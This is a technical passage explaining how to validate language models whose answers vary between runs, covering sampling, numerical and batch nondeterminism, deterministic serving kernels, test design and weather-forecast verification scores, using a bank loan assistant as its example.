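# Validating a language model whose outputs vary as a distribution, not a fixed output

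## Why one run cannot validate a model whose answers vary

A language model is a program that continues text. It builds an answer one small piece at a time, and the software that runs it usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Validation means judging whether a model is fit for a stated use, and a validator is a person or body, independent of the developer, who makes that judgment. A validator can test ordinary software by feeding in a known input and comparing the output with a stored correct one. That comparison doesn't work for a language model, so the validator has to judge a random process from a sample of its outputs. Weather forecasters and climate modellers have worked this way for decades, because tiny changes at the start of a simulation also give them many different outputs.

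Suppose a bank puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about loan eligibility. The assistant is a commercial language model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the bank writes and the customer never sees. The prompt contains the bank's lending rules, including one that requires self-employed applicants to have two years of accounts. A customer types that she has been self-employed for fourteen months and asks whether she can apply. The right answer is "not yet". An outside validator has to tell the bank whether the assistant is good enough to stay online. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) uses a similar example, a loan-approval agent that can bring security and compliance risks into the rest of a bank's processes.

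### From a prompt to a distribution of answers

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes the next set. A run is one execution of the model on one prompt. Suppose that in one run the assistant has written "You are" and the candidates for the next token are "not" (probability 0.7), "eligible" (0.2) and "likely" (0.1). The rest of the text depends on which token is drawn, so two runs can draw different tokens here and end in opposite advice.

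Temperature controls how even the probabilities are. At temperature $T$ the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 0.5$, the chance of drawing the wrong word, "eligible", falls from 20% to about 7%; at $T = 2$, it rises to 28%. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Top-p sampling instead excludes the least likely tokens. The software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$, and draws only from that set. In Google's example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a top-p of 0.5 leaves only A and B. A seed is the starting number for the pseudo-random generator that makes the draws. The same seed gives the same draws, and therefore the same text, as long as the computed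 probabilities are also the same.

Multiplying the token probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole text $y$:

$$P(y \mid x, c) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, c)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $c$ is the configuration, which covers everything a test holds fixed: weights, system prompt, sampling settings, numerical precision, serving software and hardware. The object under test is the output distribution, which consists of the probabilities of all the answers the model may give to $x$ under $c$. In *SafeLLM4SE*, a method for evaluating language models in software engineering, Ortin (2026) treats each output as one draw from this distribution, applies a metric such as pass or fail to it, and studies how the metric is distributed. The metric makes the task manageable because a validator cannot list the probability of every possible answer but can estimate the chance that an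 answer wrongly tells the customer she is eligible. That chance is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that make this error.

Users of the leading commercial models mostly can't switch off the randomness before testing. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the option that returns token probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out the sampling settings. Google has ignored these settings since Gemini 3.6 Flash and will return an error for them in later generations. Users in an OpenAI forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, report that OpenAI has deprecated the seed and never guaranteed identical outputs with it. Validators of these models can only sample from the output distribution,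 because they can't read it directly or narrow it.

Where the temperature can still be set, outputs vary even at zero because of numerical effects in the hardware and serving software. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times in each of twelve setups, and temperature zero never reduced the spread of scores. Even a perfectly repeatable setting would be of limited use to the validator if the bank ran its assistant at a different setting, because the output distribution would be different.

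### How comparison with a stored answer fails

Suppose the validator stores "You need two years of accounts, so you cannot apply yet" as the expected answer, and the assistant replies "Fourteen months falls short of the 24 we ask for." The reply is correct, but an exact-match test fails it because the wording differs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives this as a main reason exact-match testing does not carry over to language models, and *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) makes the same argument against assertions of the form "expected == actual". Huo and colleagues write that correctness has become "distributional rather than point-valued".

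Differences in wording stop being a problem if a person, a rule or a second model checks whether the reply gives the right verdict. But one correct reply is still very weak evidence of how often the model is correct.

Suppose the assistant wrongly answers "eligible" to the fourteen-month question in 10% of runs. A test that runs the question once will miss the error 90% of the time. Suppose the validator then writes 50 scenarios, each of which fails independently in 10% of runs, and runs each one once. The chance that all 50 pass is $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, so the suite nearly always reports failures, five on average, but in a different set of scenarios each time. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails while the program stays the same. They commonly rerun the failures, but doing so here does harm because it can hide real errors. If five scenarios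 failed, all five will pass on the rerun with probability $0.9^5$, about 59%, even though nothing has been fixed. Requiring all 50 scenarios to pass is no better, because an assistant that fails each scenario in only 1% of runs would still fail the suite about 40% of the time.

Real systems vary on this scale. Bjarnason and colleagues gave their agents 500 programming tasks per run, and the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst run of the same setup. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. That last figure would have been about 0.5% if the agent had the same chance of solving every task, and 34.4% if it always solved or always failed each one. The agent is evidently reliable on some tasks and unpredictable on others, and a single run can't show which are which.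 In a much smaller test, *ARIA* (2026) repeated six scenarios five times each with a language-model agent that tests car infotainment systems. Three gave the same result every time, and two gave one spurious error in five runs. Even the three consistent results are weak evidence of reliability, since a scenario with a 10% failure rate gets through five runs without failing 59% of the time.

A model's total score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary widely. If a model passes or fails each of 500 tasks as if by coin toss, its total score will stay near 50% from run to run, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and work with images, repeated its full evaluation three times for two models. The standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points, and the ranking did not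 change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 scored close to 96% in each of three runs, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that averages over a dataset can mask instability in single cases. Three repeats may be enough to rank models on a leaderboard, but the validator needs to know how the assistant does on questions like the bank customer's.

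### Which variation matters

Some variation in a model's outputs is desirable. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models (ten PhD students, two industry scientists and one faculty member) about when variation matters to them. They wanted consistent answers on matters of fact, but diverse outputs for creative writing and for generating artificial training data, where too much uniformity was a serious problem. Those who built systems for the public saw randomness as a liability, but they accepted changes in phrasing as long as the meaning and logic stayed the same.

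The participants had no common measure of similarity. One kept getting stories with different plots in which the boy was always named Joe and the dog Fido, and wondered whether to count those as similar. The study shows which distinctions practitioners draw, but not how common each view is, because the group was small and the interviewers found its members through personal contacts. For the loan assistant, the distinction is easy enough to apply, since the verdict and the rule behind it must stay constant while the wording may vary.

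In a study by Reif and colleagues, participants often looked at five to ten outputs to get a sense of a distribution, though some looked at hundreds. They also said that rare outliers matter disproportionately for reliability and safety, but such outliers often don't appear in so small a sample. A failure that occurs in 10% of runs has about a 35% chance of not appearing in ten runs, and one that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing.

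### Three questions about a distribution

Once the validator has a sample of runs, there are three different things to find out, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One test is whether the outputs agree with the truth as often as their spread implies. If the assistant answers "eligible" in 80 of 100 runs, one can read the split as an 80% probability that the customer is eligible. Over many questions with that split, the customer should then be eligible about 80% of the time. Forecasters call this agreement reliability, or calibration. Checking it requires questions with known outcomes.

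A validator may want to check whether the outputs match an accepted reference. For example, the validator may have approved the assistant in March, and the provider may have changed its serving software since then. The validator doesn't need correct answers for this check, only runs from the approved version, whose output distribution serves as the reference.

To judge whether the outputs fail rarely enough for their intended use, the bank has to define a failure, set a tolerable failure rate, and say which customers' questions the rate covers.

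An assistant can match a reference version, or be well calibrated, and still give too many wrong answers. If the March version is the reference and gave wrong advice in 10% of runs, a new version that reproduces its behavior also fails too often, while one that cuts the errors to 1% no longer matches. For calibration, suppose the assistant answers "eligible" in 60% of runs on a set of questions, and 60% of the customers really are eligible. The assistant is perfectly calibrated, but if its answers carry no further information about the individual customer, 48% of them are wrong.

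Different fields use the words "verification" and "validation" differently. In software engineering, verification usually means checking that a program meets its specification, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, use the words in a similar way for climate models: verification concerns whether the implementation is correct, and validation concerns how well the model represents the real world. They add that scientific communities disagree about both terms, and that some authors prefer "evaluation" to "validation". Meteorologists, however, use "forecast verification" for comparing forecasts with the weather that followed, which Baker and colleagues would call validation. A "verified" forecast has therefore been compared with the actual weather, whereas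 a "verified" change to climate code may have been compared only with earlier output from the same model. Bank supervisors use "validation" for the whole independent review of whether a model suits its purpose. The loan assistant's validator has to do this kind of review, and can use methods from both weather forecasting and climate modelling.

### The vocabulary of a statistical verdict

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that is kept unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Here, the null hypothesis is that the assistant gives wrong advice on the fourteen-month question in at most 1% of runs. The validator decides beforehand to make 100 independent runs and to reject the assistant if four or more give wrong advice.

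The false alarm rate is the probability of rejecting an assistant that meets the standard. Under this rule, it is 1.8% for an assistant that errs in exactly 1% of runs. Power is the probability of detecting a real departure of a given size from the standard. The power is 74% if the true error rate is 5%, but only 14% if it is 2%, which is twice what the bank tolerates. A test with a low false alarm rate can therefore still be likely to miss faults that its user cares about.

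Suppose three of the 100 runs are wrong. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the null hypothesis holds, is 7.9% at an error rate of exactly 1%. People often misread it as the probability that the assistant meets the standard. Three errors are below the limit, so the assistant passes, but the evidence for it is weak. A 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples, runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the assistant could be wrong eight times as often as the bank allows. A stricter validator would reverse the null hypothesis and presume that the assistant errs too often until the runs show otherwise. A small sample would then make it harder for the assistant to pass, not easier.

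All these figures assume that the runs are independent. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, this assumption is weaker for agents that work in many steps, each depending on the last, and correlated errors can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

A confidence interval is also easy to confuse with the spread of the runs themselves. Ortin separates the two with made-up scores for three models on a coding benchmark:

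| Model | One run | Mean of 100 runs | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.658 | 0.328 | 0.152 | 0.298–0.358 |
| B | 0.424 | 0.529 | 0.175 | 0.495–0.563 |
| C | 0.425 | 0.540 | 0.344 | 0.473–0.607 |

Anyone who relied on one run would choose A, the worst of the three. B and C have nearly the same mean, but C's scores vary about twice as widely. Another thousand runs would narrow the interval around C's mean, which shows how precisely the tester knows the average, but would not reduce the standard deviation, which shows how much the model's results differ from run to run.

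## Where the variation between runs comes from

A sample of runs shows how widely a model's results spread but not why, and the validator needs to know why to design the test. A hundred runs of the bank's assistant in one afternoon will reveal variation that occurs because the software draws tokens at random, but they may miss variation that occurs because the server is busy at noon and idle at night.

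### Random draws

Many serving programs draw tokens with a method called the Gumbel-Max trick, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use to check a provider's tokens against a trusted copy of the model. The model gives each token $i$ a raw score $\ell_i$, called a logit. The software adds random noise $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, and takes the token with the highest total:

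$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

The seed determines the noise, which disappears at temperature zero. The software then uses greedy decoding, taking the most likely token at each step. Runs still diverge, but later. Bjarnason and colleagues located the first token where two runs of the same coding agent differed. For one agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the logits must have differed between runs.

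### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent. Every addition rounds its result to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total. In exact arithmetic $(a+b)+c$ equals $a+(b+c)$. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and the lab, an AI company, show how this fails for 0.1, $10^{20}$ and $-10^{20}$:

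$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Next to $10^{20}$, the 0.1 is too small to survive rounding. It survives only if the two large numbers cancel first.

Language models often run in a 16-bit format called BF16, where the order of addition can change the result even when the numbers are much closer in size. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent only numbers about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds back to 1, and so does adding 0.0027 after that. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

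These errors are usually harmless. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) explains that, in medical models, a numerical difference does no harm while the leading answer has a large margin, but becomes visible when it changes which answer leads. Yuan and colleagues found such a change between two greedy runs. In one run, "know" led "have" as the next token by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The runs therefore wrote different words at that point, and each later token depended on a different text.

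### How other users' requests change an answer

A common explanation for why the order of addition changes between runs is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. Thinking Machines Lab calls this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis and quotes a version of it from the paper by Yuan and colleagues.

The lab rejects this hypothesis based on a simple test. When a GPU multiplies the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit, even though the GPU uses both floating-point numbers and many cores at once. The hypothesis requires atomic adds, in which cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. A language model's forward pass, the computation that produces the logits, usually contains none. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests therefore computes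 the same results.

To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and a customer's request is rarely batched with the same requests twice. The work runs in kernels, small GPU programs that each perform one operation, and the size of the batch affects how a kernel divides its additions among the cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, two cores share the work and compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four requests, each core handles whole requests, so a single core computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. The rounding can differ, so the answer a customer gets can depend on how many other people are using the server. Batch invariance is the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on the other requests processed with it.

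Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, so outputs with different wording do not necessarily disagree on the facts.

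Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at temperature zero on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark, sending 8, 64 or all of the requests at once. The text changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because gains and losses nearly cancelled. Similarly, in a smaller test in *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), increasing the batch size from one to eight changed five or six of 225 answers and the total score by at most three. Load can therefore change whether a particular customer gets the right advice even when it barely affects the benchmark average.

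Batch size matters mainly because it influences which kernels run. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) compared 8 with 256 simultaneous requests while keeping the choice of kernels the same, and 99.3% of the token log-probabilities agreed. Xin and colleagues explain that load still matters in ordinary service because the serving program chooses kernels and their settings based on quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch. The order of addition also depends on whether the server has cached its computation for the start of a prompt from an earlier request. A validator who tests only on a lightly loaded server may never trigger the kernels that run at peak load.

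### Kernels that give the same result in any batch

Thinking Machines Lab removed the dependence by performing each request's additions in the same order regardless of the batch. Three operations in the forward pass needed this change because they sum many numbers.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token. The batch-invariant kernel processes each list on a single core, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle. An ordinary kernel would split the list to use those cores.

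Matrix multiplication is harder because fast libraries change the block size, the hardware instruction and how sums are split depending on the shape of the input. The lab compiled one configuration and used it for every shape, which made it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

In attention, the model combines information from the earlier tokens of a text. The server caches data on those tokens and may process a text whole or in parts, so the kernel has to add in the same order either way. The lab first writes the new tokens' data into the cache, so that old and new data always have the same layout. It then fixes the size of each piece of the sum instead of the number of pieces. For 1,000 cached tokens, an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 in one batch and a different number of pieces in another, while the batch-invariant kernel always uses three pieces of 256 and one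 of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, but generation was slower. On one GPU, the serving program vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs from the smaller Qwen3-8B with its default settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds.

Developers of the main open-source serving programs quickly adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, also from September 2025, reports that it slowed SGLang by about 34% on average. In sets of 50 trials, SGLang's ordinary mode produced as many as 18 distinct outputs for a prompt, while its deterministic mode always produced one. vLLM also has a batch-invariant mode. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried its initial code on several small models and found none of them batch-invariant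 on their machines, though they did not try the model that vLLM's developers had used. Their small replication suggests that validators should check such a mode before relying on it.

The mode has since matured, though vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels it a beta version in late 2026. The page lists tested models from more than a dozen families. The mode at first required NVIDIA's newest data-center chips, but now also supports AMD and Intel hardware. vLLM-Ascend's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta version for Ascend chips.

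The built-in deterministic modes are still slow. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* measured vLLM's mode at 55% of normal throughput, and Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant kernels. Newer methods are much faster. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but pad every batch to the same size while the model generates text, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant approaches. Xin and colleagues fix only the few values through which the batch affects which kernels are chosen. Their method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can now get repeatable output with a modest slowdown, but the validator of a hosted model depends on what the provider offers.

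Output is also repeatable only under narrow conditions. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, kernel version, number format and number of GPUs sharing the model. Above temperature zero, the random noise must also be independent of the batch. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling.

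### Expert routing

Many large models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch. As Karvonen and colleagues note, the experts that process a customer's token can then depend on what other customers have asked. Rounding can also change which of two nearly tied experts the router chooses, just as it can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens.

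A limit on how many tokens each expert can process makes a request's output depend on the rest of its batch. This happens even in exact arithmetic, so fixing the order of addition does not remove the dependence. The guarantee given by Xin and colleagues assumes that each output is mathematically a function of its own input. Some 8-bit number formats also break this assumption, because they rescale the numbers of the whole batch together. Mixture-of-experts models that meet the assumption can be fully repeatable, as Qwen3-30B-A3B was in tests by Xin and colleagues.

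### Hardware and software

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasons at length before it answers. In BF16, its accuracy on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, which is fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points, though more than 90% of the outputs diverged at some point. In FP32, only 2.2% diverged, and the standard deviation fell to 0.12 points. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time, which makes it impractical for many services.

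Changing the serving program can have a larger effect than rounding. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept each model's weights the same, used greedy decoding, sent one request at a time on one type of GPU, and changed only the serving program. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of the GSM8K problems with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. For Qwen3 4B, the gap between the best and worst programs on the same benchmark was only 0.4 points. The success rate of attempts to get forbidden answers from the DeepSeek model also varied by 8.9 points.

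Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to numerical drift and partly to default settings, such as how a program adjusts logits before picking a token. A validator can find and correct default settings and so should not treat all of the 16.6-point gap as unavoidable noise. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a smaller change, switching only the attention software inside one serving program, altered the output on 39% to 55% of prompts.

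### Tools and environments

An agent acts on the results of its own actions, so a small difference between runs can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which an agent had to fix the Paginator class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

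The environment can also add variation, because web pages change, tools time out and machines run short of memory. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Anthropic ran the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark with six allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the smallest and the largest. Extra resources mostly prevented spurious crashes, up to about three times the specified amount. Beyond that, they let agents solve problems that they could not solve with less. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0 so that they do not influence the scores.

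Resetting the environment does not make an agent repeatable. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, restores the same starting state before each run, yet three runs of one agent on one task scored between 0 and 0.679. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which agents improved a program that predicts flight delays. Six pairings of an agent and a model each ran 52 times with the same data, prompt, budget and type of machine. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107 on the paper's accuracy scale, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Retraining a program an agent had delivered changed its score by only about 0.0002, so almost all the variation came from the agents and the hosted models behind them.

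### Why a repeatable answer is still one draw

Thinking Machines Lab treats nondeterminism as a fault that engineers can and should fix. That view is hard to dispute for debugging, because if a deterministic server gives a different output for the same input, something in the system has changed. Determinism also lets someone replay a disputed answer, though it does little to show that the answer is right.

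Suppose the bank runs its assistant at temperature zero on a deterministic server. The validator asks the fourteen-month question 100 times and gets the same correct answer each time. These runs provide no more information than a single run. A customer who writes "a year and two months" instead of "fourteen months" gives the model a different input, which may change the token it picks where two are almost equally likely.

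The variation has moved from runs to wordings. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the assistant fails on wording $i$, and $\bar q$ the average over the wordings that customers use. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the variance of one customer's result has two parts:

$$\bar q(1-\bar q) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\,q_i(1-q_i)\,]}_{\text{between runs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q_i)}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

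A deterministic server with greedy decoding makes every $q_i$ either 0 or 1, so there is no variance between runs and all the variance is between wordings. A customer faces the same risk whether 10% of wordings always fail or every wording fails in 10% of runs. In the first case, however, the validator can't find the failures by repeating a question and has to try new wordings.

There is good evidence that wording matters this much. Bjarnason and colleagues cite studies in which changes in spacing, punctuation, capitalization or the order of examples substantially shifted performance. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic CHAOS* that models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the prompts were paraphrased, reordered or slightly garbled.

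Joshi and colleagues conclude that determinism is the wrong goal and that developers should aim for stable output distributions and stable meaning instead. Their evidence counts mainly against testing with greedy decoding. Repeatable computation is compatible with distributional testing as long as the seeds vary. For example, a deterministic server can sample at temperature 1 with 100 different seeds, giving 100 different draws that the validator can reproduce one by one.

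Testing an assistant with greedy decoding can also give a misleading picture of how it performs at the temperature customers will use. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one agent that solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Another scored about the same at 0.2 and zero, so the effect depends on the model.

Greedy decoding also exaggerates the effect of rounding. In the example with "know" and "have", the rounding difference changed the greedy choice, but with sampling at temperature 1 it would have moved the probability of "know" only from about 50% to 47%. The sampling experiments of Yuan and colleagues are consistent with this. They averaged 64 runs on AIME 2024 in each of six setups, and the averages in BF16 had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.9 points. They attribute such spreads largely to numerical precision, and in FP32 the spread was smaller for three of the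 four models but larger for the fourth. However, with 30 problems and 64 runs, random draws alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points. The evidence that rounding changes which answer a customer gets is therefore much clearer than the evidence that it changes the output distribution. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many runs where the budget allows it, and using FP32 when relying on a single greedy run.

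Finally, a score can be repeatable and still misleading. In the GSM8K comparison by Pape and colleagues, each of the six programs gave the DeepSeek model the same score on all twelve seeds, including the two programs whose scores were 16.6 points apart. If the validator tests with one program and the bank uses another, the validator's score may not reflect the performance the bank's customers get, even if it is perfectly repeatable.

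### What to hold fixed and what to vary

An ensemble is a set of runs of one model that differ only in small perturbations or random draws. The validator has to choose what differs between runs. A sensible rule is to vary whatever will vary for the assistant's customers and hold constant anything that would make it a different product if changed.

| Source of variation | In the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
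| Weights, system prompt, sampling settings | Fix at the values used in service | Other values define another output distribution |
| Number format, serving program and version | Fix and record | Changing the program can move scores by many points |
| Random seeds | Vary | Repeating a seed may only repeat a draw |
| Server load | Vary from quiet to busy | Load changes the kernels and sometimes the answer |
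| Type and number of GPUs | Vary only if the service does | Each hardware setup is a separate configuration |
| Wording of the question | Vary, and record separately from repeats | Repeats cannot reveal a wording that always fails |
| Tools and stored data | Reset before each run, then test other realistic states | Leftovers from one run can affect the next |
| Time and memory limits | Fix at the values used in service | Generous limits can make an agent look more capable |

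The provider of a hosted model makes some of these choices. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed their agent versions and model names, but the provider could change the software build, the load or the routing at any time. They counted any such changes as part of the variation they measured. The bank's validator can do the same, but should spread the runs over different hours and days and record when each took place. A hundred requests sent within one minute may share a batch or a machine, in which case they aren't the independent draws that the statistics assume.

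Including every setup that might be acceptable in the ensemble makes real faults harder to detect. In their checks of providers, Karvonen and colleagues allow the trusted runs to come from a pool of different GPU types and other accepted setups. But when they pooled two types of GPU for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the harmless differences between them largely hid a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Detection was much stronger when the trusted runs and the runs being checked used the same hardware. If the bank's assistant runs on only one type of GPU, the ensemble's runs should all use that type.

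## How weather forecasters verify a forecast distribution, and what carries over

A single day's weather can't show whether a forecaster was right to give a 70% chance of rain, because both rain and dry weather are possible under that forecast, as they are under a forecast of 40% or 90%. The forecaster has to collect many days with a 70% forecast and count how often it rained. If it rained on only 40 of 100 such days, the forecasts were almost certainly too high. If the true chance were 70% and the days were independent, 40 or fewer rainy days would occur less than once in a million such samples.

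UCAR's *Verification*, a training lesson from a consortium of American universities, explains how to verify an ensemble's forecast probabilities. The forecast probability of an event is the share of ensemble members that predict it. The forecaster pools cases from a large region over about a month and plots the forecast probabilities against how often the events happened. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, a perfectly reliable ensemble lies on the diagonal. In the lesson's example, events with a forecast probability of 70% happened only about 40% of the time. Events happened 86% of the time when every member predicted them and 3% of the time when none did. A forecaster can use this record to correct the next forecast by lowering the ensemble's probability.

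### Reliability, resolution and sharpness

A forecast can be reliable without any skill. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly reliable but gives no information beyond that average. These forecasts lack resolution, which measures how much the observed frequency differs between groups of days that received different forecasts. If it rains on 80% of the days with high forecasts and 5% of the days with low ones, the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

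Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is. A forecast of 2% or 97% is sharper than one of 50%. Sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, so a sharp forecast can still be wrong. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to choose between announcing 0% and 100% is as sharp as possible but has no resolution. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017), a technical survey of these methods, describes the usual aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

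### Scores for yes-or-no forecasts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Zero is a perfect score, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. Group the cases by forecast value, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ cases with forecast $p_k$ and observed frequency $\bar o_k$, and let $\bar o$ be the frequency over all cases. Then

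$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o\,(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The reliability term is a penalty, despite its name, so zero is best. Resolution lowers the score. The uncertainty term depends only on how common the event is, so the forecaster can't change it. In the town with 30% wet days, it equals 0.21, which is also the total score of the forecaster who always says 30%.

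Uncertainty differs between places and seasons, so Brier scores from different sets of cases aren't directly comparable. Forecasters therefore often convert them to a skill score, which is 0 for a reference forecast, such as the constant 30%, and 1 for a perfect forecast.

The Brier score is also proper: on average, a forecaster can't do better than by reporting the true probability. If the true chance is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected penalty is

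$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and this is smallest at $p = q$. The absolute error $|p - o|$ looks like an equally natural choice but isn't proper. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects an absolute error of 0.42 after saying 70%, and only 0.30 after saying 100%. Exaggeration pays.

Accuracy on single runs, the usual benchmark figure for language models, has the same flaw. Suppose the evidence gives "eligible" a 70% probability of being correct. An assistant that answers "eligible" in 70% of runs and "ineligible" in the rest will be right 58% of the time, while one that always answers "eligible" will be right 70% of the time. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes the output distribution towards certainty, whether or not the evidence justifies it.

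Another proper score is the ignorance score, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the correct answer appears in none of ten runs, its estimated probability is zero and the penalty is infinite, so the Brier score is safer when there are few runs per question.

Even a proper score can rank forecasters wrongly if there are too few cases. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated five forecasters, one of whom used the true distribution, with 50-member ensembles and 1,000 observations. In one of their two experiments, two of the scores ranked the true distribution third. With a million observations, all the scores gave the expected order. The survey recommends using several scores and reporting confidence intervals.

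### Scores and checks for numbers

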